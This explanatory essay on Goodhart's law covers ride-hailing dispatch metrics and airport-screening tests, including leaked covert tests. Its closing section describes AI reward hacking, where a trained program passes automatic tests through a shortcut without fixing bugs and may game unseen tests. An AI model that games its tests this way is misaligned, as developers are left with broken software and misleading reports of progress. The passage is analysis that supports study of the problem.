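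They report the average weighted by calls, which is reasonable for judging the effect on a typical request, but the two largest cities almost determine the result. If each city counts equally, the completion rate falls slightly. A company that had promised every city better service would need to look at the results for each city.

The live gains in City I were also much smaller than the simulated ones. Completion rose by 3.6% in the simulator but by only 0.3% in the trial. The designers had tuned the program's weights on that simulator, so the simulator's score had become a target. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the program in the trial was more restricted and DiDi's business rules suited the old program.

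### Fares and drivers' income

A dispatcher that maximises revenue favours long trips and hours when fares are high. If only one car is free, it sends the car to a £30 trip rather than a £5 trip, regardless of who called first.

With a fixed commission, maximising drivers' total income is the same as maximising the platform's income, though it sounds kinder. If the platform keeps 25% of every fare, drivers get the other 75%, so whatever raises one total raises the other. Neither total measures what a driver earns in an hour. Suppose 100 drivers together earn £2,000 an hour, or £20 each. The platform recruits 50 more, riders find cars more easily, and the total rises to £2,400. The total is now 20% higher, but each driver earns £16 an hour, which is 20% less. Total and individual income rise together when the number of drivers is fixed, but recruiting can raise the total while lowering what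 each driver earns, which is another example of the causal failure.

*Learn to Earn* (Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi, 2020) compared two aims in a simulation of 5,000 drivers based on records of New York taxi rides from 2015. A learning program directed idle drivers to wait or move to another part of the city. One version maximised drivers' earnings after costs. The other maximised the number of requests served, with a reward of +1 for each pickup and −1 for each unsuccessful wait.

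Drivers could earn over $1 less per ride when the dispatcher maximised requests served rather than drivers' earnings, a drop of about 8% from an average of roughly $12. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the extra rides may take drivers to places where it is hard to find the next passenger. The results were more similar when the city had more drivers than it needed, but earnings per ride still differed. Riders' and drivers' interests already conflicted before any optimisation, and neither version failed at its aim, so Goodhart's law is not needed to explain the difference.

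In the same simulation, drivers who followed the program's advice earned more than those who went back to well-known busy spots, but their earnings fell as more drivers followed it. A trial with only a few drivers would therefore overstate what the whole fleet could gain, because drivers who take the advice change the conditions that made it good.

### Making waits more equal

The average wait can look fine while some districts get poor service. In *HCRide*, Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) examined more than a million orders from Shenzhen and found that waiting times differed greatly between the centre and the suburbs, and from hour to hour.

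A dispatcher that maximised only equality could do so by making some riders wait longer. On the straight road, matching both riders together gave waits of 2 and 3 minutes. If the first driver arrived a minute later, both riders would wait 3 minutes, which is equal but better for neither of them. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by scoring both the length of the waits and how uneven they are.

They also reject the idea that everybody in a city should wait equally long. Under their definition, riders in the same district and hour should have similar waits, but a district's expected wait rises with the number of riders per driver who prefers to work there. Suppose two districts each have 100 riders, and 50 drivers prefer one while only 10 prefer the other. With the same settings for both, a wait five times as long in the second district counts as fair. That may be realistic, but if drivers avoid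 a district because it is poor, the longer waits that result still count as fair.

In tests on the Shenzhen data, their dispatcher reduced average waits by 5.5% compared with one that minimises total waiting at each moment, and reduced unevenness within districts by 16.7%. They also trained versions with other definitions of fairness. A version trained to equalise everyone's waits reduced average waits by about as much, but reduced unevenness within districts by only 7.3%. They judged all the versions by the same measure, based on the variance of waiting times, which doesn't necessarily show which was best for the person who waited longest.

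Drivers' preferences were treated as a limit instead of a goal. At most 15% of orders were supposed to take drivers to districts they tend to avoid. The share of such orders fell from 18.2% to about 14.7%. Once it was under the limit, reducing it further did not improve the dispatcher's score, so the dispatcher had little incentive to do so.

### How a busy platform can serve fewer people

Many platforms have promised some version of the nearest-car rule, in which a rider who requests a trip gets an available car straight away. When demand is very high, this rule can reduce the number of trips the platform completes. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2025), in *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, call this a "wild goose chase". The economist Richard Arnott described the possibility in 1996, but he was looking for the best way to run a taxi service and treated it as a curiosity.

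The explanation starts from the fact that every working driver is free, on the way to a rider, or carrying one. If Q trips begin each minute, the average pickup takes T minutes and the average trip takes t minutes, then

drivers = free drivers + T × Q + t × Q

and therefore

Q = (drivers − free drivers) / (T + t)

When fewer drivers are free, more are busy, which raises the top of the fraction. But the nearest free driver is also further away, which raises T and so the bottom of the fraction.

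Suppose a city has 100 drivers and an average trip takes 15 minutes. If free cars are spread evenly over a flat area, the distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so we can model the pickup time as 30/√(free drivers) minutes.

| Free drivers | Average pickup (minutes) | Drivers on the way to a rider | Drivers carrying a rider | Trips per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
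| 36 | 5 | 16 | 48 | 192 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 28 | 56 | 224 |
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 48 | 192 |
| 1 | 30 | 66 | 33 | 132 |

The city completes 192 trips an hour whether 36 drivers are free or only 4, but every rider waits three times as long when only 4 are free. When only one driver is free, two thirds of the fleet is driving to pickups and only a third is carrying riders.

Suppose a concert ends and many people request taxis at once. As the dispatcher sends out free cars, the next rider gets a more distant one. That driver takes longer to arrive and so is unavailable for longer, which leaves even fewer free cars for the following rider. Pickups then take even longer, so drivers complete fewer trips and earn less. At £8 a trip, a driver in this city earns about £18 an hour when 16 drivers are free and less than £11 when only one is. Some drivers go home, which makes the shortage worse.

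Street taxis don't have this problem, because the driver picks up whoever is standing at the kerb. When many people want a taxi, they may wait a long time, but no driver has to cross the city to reach them.

A dispatcher judged by how many requests it matches immediately would score well throughout the collapse. Matching one more request adds a trip on a quiet evening but reduces the total number of trips when demand is very high, so this is an extremal failure. The dispatcher also causes the extreme conditions itself by using up the free cars.

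Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017) derive a warning sign that a platform can check in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, an earlier draft of the same work. The chase begins when the number of free drivers falls below a certain fraction of the number on the way to a rider. That fraction is the percentage by which pickup time falls when the number of free drivers rises by 1%. It is one half in the example, and they estimated it at between a quarter and a half for Uber in Manhattan.

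They then examined Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. For a given number of drivers, trips rose with pickup time up to a point and then fell, as the model predicts. When the warning sign indicated that free drivers were too scarce, pickup times, cancellations and the share of unserved riders rose steeply, and the share of people who requested a trip dropped sharply. Bad weather or traffic could also cause some of this, but the theory predicted roughly where the trouble should start, and general disruption wouldn't be expected to start there.

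### Raising prices or limiting distance

In an ordinary market, people usually buy more when the price falls. During a wild goose chase, a lower fare brings more requests but longer pickups and fewer completed trips. A higher fare does the opposite. If it deters enough people that the city in the table goes from 4 free drivers to 16, trips rise from 192 to 224 an hour and the average pickup becomes half as long. Drivers' earnings also rise, so more drivers come to work.

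A platform could avoid the chase by charging a high price all week. Surge pricing also avoids it, but raises fares only when demand is high and keeps them lower the rest of the time. In the 2017 draft's main calculation, with a separate price for each hour of the week, the best single price was at the 92nd percentile of the surge prices, so surge pricing would cost riders more than the single price in only about 13 of the week's 168 hours. A platform that couldn't surge might have to raise its ordinary fare, which is the fare critics usually compare surge fares with.

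Castillo and colleagues prove that in their model, raising prices during a chase benefits drivers and the platform and increases total welfare. The effect on riders is less certain, because those who still travel pay more but wait less. Welfare here means the benefit to riders, valued by what they are willing to pay, minus the cost of drivers' time. A person with little money therefore counts for little, a difficulty Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised about markets in general.

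The interests of the platform and the public only partly coincide. According to the draft, a platform that can set fares and drivers' pay separately will pay drivers less if it maximises its own revenue than if it maximises welfare. Its fares may be higher or lower.

The alternative is to limit how far a driver may go to pick somebody up. If no free car is within the limit, the rider waits in a queue until one is. This also prevents the chase, but riders in the queue don't know how long they will wait. The draft reports that product leaders at Uber would be reluctant to give up showing riders a car on its way as soon as they order, because riders like it. The published version concludes that some changes to matching can avoid the problem, but surge pricing performs better. One of the three researchers works for Uber, and the data came from Uber, so independent confirmation would be useful.

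The measure a platform uses can bias this comparison. Suppose the limit makes a rider queue for 5 minutes and then wait 7.5 minutes for a nearby car, while immediate matching assigns a car that takes 15 minutes to arrive. The limit gets the rider picked up 2.5 minutes sooner. But if the platform measures how quickly the app assigns a car, the limit looks worse, because it adds a 5-minute delay before the match.

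The limit also has to suit the conditions. Li, Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2025), in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms*, use a mathematical model to show that, with the same riders and drivers, nearest-car dispatch can settle into either a good state or a wild goose chase. A badly chosen limit may not prevent the chase. They propose two limits, one for when a rider calls and one for when a driver becomes free, and adjust both to the supply of drivers. In their model, this leaves only one stable state, which has no chase. They have so far tested the method only in simulations.

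With a strict limit, the platform can also turn away riders it could have served. Chaudhari and colleagues simulated a platform that matched riders only with drivers in the same zone, about two miles across, which ruled out wild goose chases. About 5% of requests went unserved, and drivers could have reached more than 70% of those within 15 minutes. Whether the platform should serve them depends on how many other riders would lose a nearby car.

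### When drivers respond to the measure

The drivers in this section have so far mostly gone where the dispatcher sent them, but real drivers also work out how the dispatcher measures them. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews studies in which Uber drivers infer hidden rules from clues and small tests, then share what they find.

A surge-pricing program measures shortages partly by how many drivers are online. If drivers log off together, the program detects a shortage and raises the price, and they can then log back on to earn it. Schröder and colleagues (2020) found unusual driver shortages linked to dynamic pricing at 137 locations around the world. In a later theoretical model, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that such log-offs can be stable because no driver gains by deviating, so prices keep cycling up and down. A minimum price removes the cycle in their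 model. We can't tell from the observed shortages how many drivers were deliberately raising the price, since drivers may also stay offline because business is slow.

Suppose ten drivers normally complete 20 trips an hour at £8 each. A log-off then raises the fare to £14, and they complete only 12. Their combined income rises from £160 to £168 an hour, but eight riders an hour get no car. A dispatcher judged by total driver income would count this as an improvement. The log-off is an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because the number of drivers online indicated a shortage only while drivers had no reason to manipulate it.

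Drivers may also refuse trips that a surge makes less attractive. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2022) showed that multiplying every fare by the same surge factor rewards drivers for being selective. Suppose fares are normally £1 a minute and double during a surge, which will last another 10 minutes. A driver who accepts two 5-minute trips and then does 35 minutes of ordinary work earns £20 plus £35, or £55 in total. A driver who turns those trips down, waits 5 minutes and gets a 40-minute trip at the surge rate earns £80 in the same 45 minutes. So surge pricing, which is meant to help people get a car when cars are scarce, can make it harder to get one for a short trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh also designed a form of surge pay that removes this incentive.

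Drivers can game bonuses and location data more crudely. If a platform pays a bonus for each completed trip, drivers can collect it for trips that nobody needed. If the dispatcher sends the car that reports the nearest position, a driver can report a false position and get work that should have gone to someone else. These are adversarial failures too, but a minimum fare wouldn't prevent them. The platform would need evidence that the passenger or the location was genuine.

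Platforms could try to keep their rules secret, but this will soon be harder in the European Union. Member states have until December 2026 to put into national law a directive that requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their automated decisions, including those about pay. Drivers want this information. Rao and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million posts on drivers' forums and found that the rules drivers asked about most were those for pricing, promotions, routing and dispatch.

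Wang and Fielbaum tested what might happen if drivers gave the published rules to an AI assistant. In their simulation of Manhattan, a language model made the decisions for each of 500 drivers and tried to maximise that driver's income after costs. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to zones where it had just lost requests (a reactive policy) or where it forecast demand (an anticipatory policy).

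Drivers declined about 80% of these offers without the rules and about 25% with them, under both policies. Publishing the rules reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% under the reactive policy and left it unchanged under the anticipatory one. The policies differed more when only some drivers had an AI assistant and the rest did as they were told. The assisted drivers mostly took fares from the others under the reactive policy, but under the anticipatory policy they served passengers whom the platform would otherwise have lost.

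A regressional failure may explain part of the difference, although Wang and Fielbaum don't test this. A zone that has just lost many requests may have lost them by chance, so recent losses are a noisy guide to where the next riders will be.

These results come from simulated drivers with no memory, who couldn't learn to coordinate a log-off. Even so, the results cast doubt on obedience as a measure of driver performance. Under the anticipatory policy, self-interested drivers who turned down some of the platform's offers produced about 10% to 12% more driver income, platform profit and completed service than drivers who accepted every offer.

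## Airport screening: how do you score success against a rare event?

An airport checkpoint exists to prevent attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. Attackers are extremely rare among passengers. If a screener misses a weapon and its owner never uses it, the miss may never be discovered. Someone who abandons a planned attack because of the checkpoint also leaves no record.

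A long period without a successful attack is weaker evidence of good screening than it seems. Suppose attackers try a country's checkpoints at random, on average twice in ten years. If screeners stop 90% of attempts, the chance of a decade with no successful attack is about 82%. If they stop only half, it is still about 37%. A clean decade is therefore only a little more than twice as likely with good screeners as with mediocre ones. A checkpoint's fearsome reputation might also deter every attacker, in which case its record would stay clean however badly its screeners performed.

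### One threat among a million passengers

Accuracy, the share of passengers the checkpoint classifies correctly, is an obvious substitute, but a checkpoint can be highly accurate without catching any threats. If one passenger in a million carries a real threat, a checkpoint that lets everyone through makes one mistake per million passengers, so it is 99.9999% accurate.

A checkpoint that looks for threats has a detection rate, the share of real threats it catches, and a false alarm rate, the share of harmless passengers it flags. If one passenger in a million is a threat, a checkpoint with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags about 50,000 harmless people per million passengers and catches an average of 0.9 threats. Its accuracy is about 95%, compared with 99.9999% for a checkpoint that flags no one.

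| Policy | Accuracy | Harmless people flagged per million | Expected catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave everyone through | 99.9999% | 0 | 0 |
| Flag only the most suspicious | 99% | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| Flag more freely | 95% | 50,000 | 0.9 |
| Search everyone completely | 0.0001% | 999,999 | 1 |

Each step down the table adds more false alarms per extra catch. The second policy produces about 17,000 false alarms per expected catch. Moving from the second to the third adds 133,000 for each extra catch, and moving from the third to the last adds 9.5 million.

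To choose between the policies, somebody has to decide how many needless searches they would accept to stop one threat. At 100,000 searches, the second policy scores 60,000 − 10,000 = 50,000 and the third scores 90,000 − 50,000 = 40,000, so the second, which makes fewer needless searches, is better. At a million searches, the third scores much higher. Scoring by accuracy avoids this decision only by treating a missed bomb and a needless bag search as equally bad.

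Under the third policy, only about one flagged passenger in 55,600 is a real threat, so an alarm justifies only a second check. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how this works at American airports, where the second check may include a pat-down or a test for traces of explosives. Suppose the second check catches 95% of the threats that reach it and clears 99% of the harmless people. It would cut false alarms from 50,000 to 500, while expected catches would fall only from 0.9 to about 0.86. It can't catch threats that the first check missed.

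### What a pile of confiscated items proves

The number of prohibited items that checkpoints find is an unreliable measure of success, because it depends on how many items people bring as well as on how well screeners look.

| | Items carried | Detection rate | Seizures | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier year | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Later year | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 | 400 |

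In the later year, screeners are better and travellers bring fewer prohibited items. Misses fall by 90%, but seizures also fall, by 40%, so a manager judged by seizures would appear to have done worse. If the years were reversed, seizures would rise by two thirds and the manager would appear to have improved, even though ten times as many items got through.

An independent estimate of the detection rate would solve this, since 6,000 seizures at a 60% detection rate would mean 10,000 items were carried. But the result is sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the estimate were 80% when the true rate was 60%, the manager would infer that 7,500 items were carried and 1,500 were missed, when screeners had really missed 4,000.

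Many seized items also have little to do with attacks. Officials at San Francisco's airport confiscated so many box cutters and knives that logging them in a national incident database took up a lot of staff time, according to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). Finding a penknife that a traveller forgot about doesn't show that screeners would find something a person had worked hard to hide.

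Security breaches are also hard to count. TSA had 28 categories of incident, and an airport could plausibly file a passenger alarm that a screener failed to resolve under either of two. TSA managers told the inspector general that airports reported very differently as a result. In San Francisco, TSA investigators found five incidents over five months that they considered unreported breaches. The inspector general reviewed the same five, concluded that only one needed reporting, and found no sign that anyone had hidden it on purpose. An airport that defined breaches narrowly could therefore look safer than one that defined them broadly, even if the same things happened at both checkpoints.

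### Stops and arrests in place of terrorists

In TSA's behaviour detection programme, officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, referred those who showed enough of them for extra screening, and sometimes called the police. The programme had no terrorists to count, so its managers used referrals and arrests as a more distant proxy for success.

GAO's earlier *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013) reviewed the evidence on the programme, which had cost TSA about $900 million since 2007. Research reviews covering more than 400 studies had found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as they would by guessing, or slightly better. At the 49 airports GAO examined, officers made about 61,000 referrals over two years. Police became involved in about 8,700 of them and made 365 arrests, or about six for every thousand referrals.

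Arrests for outstanding warrants, drugs or immigration offences may be worth making, but they don't show that an officer can recognise a terrorist. They don't even show skill at finding ordinary offenders unless random selection would have produced fewer arrests. If the same questioning would have led to the arrest of six in every thousand travellers picked at random, 61,000 random stops would have produced about as many arrests. DHS commissioned a comparison with random selection, published in 2011, which reported that the officers did much better than chance at picking out passengers with fake documents, prohibited items or grounds for arrest. GAO considered the study's design too weak to settle the matter. Even a stronger study would have had to assume that people who carry false papers behave like people who plan to blow up an aircraft.

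*Racial Profiling Rife at Airport, U.S. Officers Say* (Michael Schmidt and Eric Lichtblau, *New York Times*, 2012) reports that more than 30 behaviour detection officers at Boston's Logan airport alleged that colleagues were singling out Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern passengers. The officers blamed pressure from managers to make more stops, searches and referrals to police. They said colleagues believed that stopping minorities was more likely to turn up drugs, warrants or immigration problems. Whether or not the allegations were true, an officer who needs a certain number of police referrals has more reason to look for people likely to have some other trouble with the law than for the rare person planning an attack.

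### The part of the job that everyone can see

Queues are much easier to measure than security. Passengers notice them, journalists film them, and an airport can time them all day. Small changes in screening speed can also have a large effect on them. Suppose 150 passengers an hour arrive at random at a lane that can handle 180. In the standard mathematical model of a single queue, a passenger takes 2 minutes on average to get through. If the lane can handle only 160, the average is 6 minutes. Screening that is 11% slower triples the delay, so a manager under pressure about queues can shorten them a lot by having screeners spend slightly less time on each bag. The queue figures won't show any resulting loss of detection.

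The choice of equipment involves the same tradeoff. TSA is installing computed tomography scanners, which produce three-dimensional images of carry-on bags, at checkpoints across the country. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist who helped design PreCheck, accepts in *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security* (2026) that these scanners can find threats the older X-ray machines may miss. But they are slower, cause bottlenecks and cost up to $800,000 each, compared with up to $65,000 for the older machines. He would keep the older machines in the PreCheck lanes, which are faster lanes for people who have passed a background check, and use the new scanners for everybody else.

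Some invented figures show why this might work. Suppose the old machine catches 70% of threats and the new one 90%, and PreCheck members are half of all passengers but carry only 2% of the threats. With new machines in every lane, the checkpoint catches 90% of threats. With new machines only in the ordinary lanes, it catches 89.6% with about half as many new machines. But if attackers pass the background check and half of all threats move to the PreCheck lanes, detection falls to 80%.

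So the case for lighter screening depends on how well the vetting works, and TSA once gathered very little evidence about that. GAO found that TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 possible attacks through PreCheck lanes. One of TSA's two testing offices planned 30 scenarios for the following year, and only one of them involved a PreCheck lane.

The most public dispute over queues and detection concerns shoes. TSA began making passengers take them off in 2006, several years after a man on a flight to the United States tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the rule on 8 July 2025. Fox News' *Dem lawmaker calls for TSA to bring back shoes-off airport security policy* quotes her prediction that this would "drastically decrease passenger wait times" without lowering security standards.

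The inspector general then sent undercover testers through checkpoints and became concerned that the scanners were not good enough to support the new policy. His final report came out on 1 November 2025, but almost nobody could read it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, published in March 2026, revealed that DHS had limited a key finding to 13 people, none of them among TSA's leaders. TSA, which could have fixed the problem, therefore couldn't discuss it with the inspector general's office. Noem testified that all the recommendations had been carried out. The inspector general wrote on 4 March that he had received no evidence of this, and his office listed the recommendations as "open and unresolved".

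DHS and TSA dispute this account. According to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, their spokespeople called the inspector general's warning misleading, said TSA had taken every recommended step, and cited more than 1,000 undercover tests. That many tests could be very good evidence, but only alongside the number that screeners passed.

In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA bring back the old rule (CBS News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*). In September a former aviation security agent complained to CBS's Boston station that TSA wasn't focused enough on security (*Is the TSA making airport security more convenient at the expense of safety?*). Jacobson thinks it would be premature to end the limits on liquids, the next popular change, before undercover testers have tried the new scanners.

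Suppose that letting passengers keep their shoes on saves 2 million people a day 20 seconds each. That is about 4 million hours a year, worth roughly $120 million at $30 an hour. If a successful attack would cost $10 billion, the change pays for itself as long as it allows fewer than one extra attack in about 80 years. The time saved can be measured immediately, but no attack record could distinguish one extra attack in 50 years from one in 150. The only practical evidence is how often screeners miss prohibited items sent through as tests.

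### Looking for something that is almost never there

People search less well when they rarely find anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

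Wolfe and his co-authors found that volunteers gave up searching sooner when targets were rare. Later experiments suggested that people also become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target. Both habits are reasonable for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, since "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer. A screener who drifts towards always giving that answer approaches the 99.9999% accuracy of the checkpoint that waves everyone through.

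Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that some of these misses were slips of the finger by people used to pressing the "no" key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group responded by testing volunteers on harder pictures that resembled luggage, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new TSA officers at the end of their training. The officers found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. After a short run with many threats and feedback on each answer, they did better on the next batch with few threats than they had before. Working screeners see threats in far fewer than 5% of bags, so the laboratory figures may understate the problem, but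 nobody can run the experiment with a threat in only one bag in a million.

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats by using threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who flags it learns straight away that it was a fake. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and their misses on these tests can be counted because the software records which images contain a fake. If a screener checks 500 bags a shift and one in a hundred has a fake, 100 shifts provide 500 tests, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

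That estimate applies only to the fakes. Screeners should look equally hard for real weapons that resemble the pictures in the library, but experienced screeners may come to recognise the pictures, and a real attacker may carry something that isn't in the library. The software also tests only the person reading the X-ray image, and somebody else might search the bag badly afterwards. A screener who stopped every bag would catch every fake, so the figure means little without the false alarm rate.

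### Pretend attackers

Covert tests cover more of the process, because a tester posing as a passenger tries to get a fake bomb or weapon past both the machines and the screeners.

The best-known result comes from *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Officials briefed on an unpublished inspector general's report told ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an alarm went off, but the officer who did the follow-up search still didn't find the item.

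Three catches in 70 is a detection rate of 4%. With so few tests, the true rate for such tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, but even 12% would be terrible.

It is less clear which attackers the 4% applies to. John Pistole, a former head of TSA, had described the testers to Congress two years earlier as "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the rate does depend on the testers' skill. If screeners catch 4% of expert attackers and 80% of clumsy ones, and a quarter of attackers are experts, they catch 61% of attackers overall. TSA could truthfully publish 4%, 61% or 80%, depending on whom its testers imitated. The expert figure still deserves attention, because a serious attacker will look for the same weaknesses that the testers do.

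Outsiders have learned little since then. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) disclosed only that new tests had found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. In September 2026 the inspector general reported on covert tests of how well checkpoints detect false identity documents. According to Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*, the tests led to six recommendations, one of which TSA rejected, but the findings aren't public. There are good reasons not to tell attackers which tests succeed, but the secrecy also means passengers can't check whether screening has improved since 2015.

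GAO's auditors saw classified results, and in 2019 they published what they could about the quality of the tests. One of TSA's two testing offices had staff at each airport organise tests with local recruits, and sent teams from headquarters around the country to run the same scenarios as a check on the local results. If the local tests were sound, the two detection rates should have been similar.

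GAO compared results from about 15,600 local and headquarters tests at checkpoints over 18 months. In each of the three half-years, screeners did better on the local tests, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for a trustworthy result. The pass rates are classified. GAO's auditors also watched 22 of these tests in person. Screeners passed every local test the auditors saw but failed many of the headquarters ones.

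The auditors found some mundane explanations. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often knew a test was under way because the testers kept using the same bag. About 80 local teams also assembled their own test items, some of which may have been easier to spot than others. These problems could have arisen without anyone intending to cheat, but nobody at the airport had much reason to fix them. By law, a screener who fails a test can't do that part of the job again until they get more training, so a failure takes up staff time and embarrasses the airport.

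TSA sent the flattering local figures to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of how well its screeners performed. An outside contractor had already found the same problem in 2015, in an earlier version of the programme. TSA told the budget office in October 2018 that it was reassessing the measure.

For checked luggage, the local and headquarters results agreed. GAO doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that the screeners of checked luggage don't meet the tester.

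From the 2018 fiscal year, TSA also judged its airport security directors by whether the two rates were close. One strength of this measure is that a director can't satisfy it by making the local tests easier. The honest way to close the gap is to make the local tests as hard as the headquarters ones. But a director could also close it by making sure screeners recognised the visitors from headquarters, and both rates would then be wrong by the same amount.

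TSA's other testing office had stricter methods, and GAO was satisfied with their quality. The office chose airports at random, tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because its managers had found no reliable way to stop word of a test from spreading. It also ran 280 tests of one scenario, enough to estimate a detection rate to within about 6 percentage points.

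Measuring weaknesses well didn't guarantee that they were fixed. Between 2015 and September 2018 this office submitted nine weaknesses to an agency-wide process for fixing them, and the process had formally resolved none. In some cases officials took up to seven months just to decide which office should start.

### When screeners knew who was coming

At San Francisco's airport, managers deliberately warned checkpoint supervisors whenever a covert test was starting. The airport was one of a handful in a trial of private screening, and Covenant Aviation Security ran its checkpoints under TSA's supervision. In February 2003 a security breach forced the evacuation of the largest terminal, disrupted more than 40 flights and cost an estimated $800,000. Later that month a news crew ran an unauthorised test of the checkpoints. Managers responded by introducing the warnings and improving the camera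 network so that a control room could follow a person from one area to the next.

Between August 2003 and May 2004, the control room used the cameras to follow government testers through the airport, while other staff followed them on foot. The control room then told checkpoints what the testers looked like and where they were, so that screeners could pass the tests. The DHS Office of Inspector General confirmed this but couldn't determine who was responsible. TSA's local managers denied telling anyone to broadcast descriptions, but Covenant's staff provided evidence that one of those managers had given the order.

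The descriptions stopped in May 2004, after a Covenant employee in the control room refused to pass them on and urged the company's managers to step in. Until January 2005, supervisors still heard when tests were beginning. The authorities learned of the practice only because a screener had written to them two months earlier. The test results couldn't have revealed it, because a pass looks the same whether screeners are good at their jobs or know who is coming.

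Suppose screeners catch 30% of testers they don't know about and 90% of those they do. If half of the tests leak, the airport's measured detection rate is 60%. An airport with no leaks, where screeners catch 50%, will look worse and may have to send its staff for retraining that the first airport needs more. The inspector general similarly complained that leaks can hide a need for more training, more staff or better equipment. In an Associated Press report carried by AviationPros, Representative Bennie Thompson asked how the public could trust the system "when managers game the system". San Francisco is a clear case of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

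A leak in 2006 was less deliberate, or at least more disputed. The inspector general had begun a series of tests at 14 airports, mainly of access controls run by airlines and airports. On 28 April, after testers had visited three of the airports, TSA's communications office sent 388 of its users a message headed "Notice of Possible Security Test", which described a tester and gave details of the methods. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that a senior TSA official who hadn't approved the message tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it. Four of them worked at airports where tests were still planned.

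Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007) reported that Kip Hawley, the head of TSA, told Congress there had been "no tip off, no cheating". TSA argued that the warning had started with airport police, that the tests didn't cover its own operations, and that the duty officer who forwarded the warning thought impostors might be probing airports. The inspector general found the claim about impostors hard to believe, because nobody had alerted the FBI or TSA's own intelligence staff. He also pointed out that the tests covered TSA's screeners.

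The inspector general established that several senior TSA officials knew about the message and didn't tell him, so his team went on to the remaining 11 airports without a chance to change its testers or methods. He didn't show that the message changed the result of any later test, but a good result at one of those airports would have been hard to interpret, whatever the duty officer intended.

Covert tests can't be completely secret. TSA's testers notify an airport's security director and the local police just before they begin, partly so that nobody hurts a tester who appears to be carrying a bomb. Even after the 2006 leak, the DHS Office of Inspector General decided to keep giving security directors advance notice, to avoid conflicts with airport operations. Under San Francisco's rule since January 2005, TSA tells the control room when a test is starting, and the control room must not tell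 the checkpoint.

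## How AI systems game their measures

Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises an AI system's score, so the system can start gaming its measure without anyone deciding that it should. At San Francisco's airport, by contrast, somebody chose to warn the screeners.

### How training strengthens a shortcut

Suppose a program learns to fix software bugs by trial and error, earning 1 point whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time. About one attempt in a thousand happens to take a shortcut that could pass the tests without fixing the bug, and these attempts pass 90% of the time. If each round of training changes how common a behaviour is in proportion to the average points it earned, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts is multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 every round.

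| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the tests | Bugs really fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 65% | 65% | 7% |
| 8 | 99% | 90% | 0.1% |

A developer who watched only the tests would see steady progress. The developer wanted working software, and the program had no plan to deceive anyone.

Training reinforces a shortcut only if the program finds it at least once and it scores better than legitimate attempts. If legitimate attempts passed 95% of the time, the same training would slowly eliminate a shortcut that passed less often. Gaming is therefore most likely on tasks that a system can't yet do legitimately. A more capable system succeeds legitimately more often, but it can also find more shortcuts, so the overall effect of greater ability isn't obvious.

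Wang and colleagues review evidence that language models that learn shortcuts on some tasks then take shortcuts on other tasks too. A model may therefore try to game a test it has never trained on.

### Exploiting, tampering and learning the wrong aim

People use "reward hacking" loosely for three failures that need different repairs.

An agent can exploit a badly written measure. A vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up can raise its score by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. The score is accurate because the vacuum did pick up that much dirt, so the fault is in the scoring rule.

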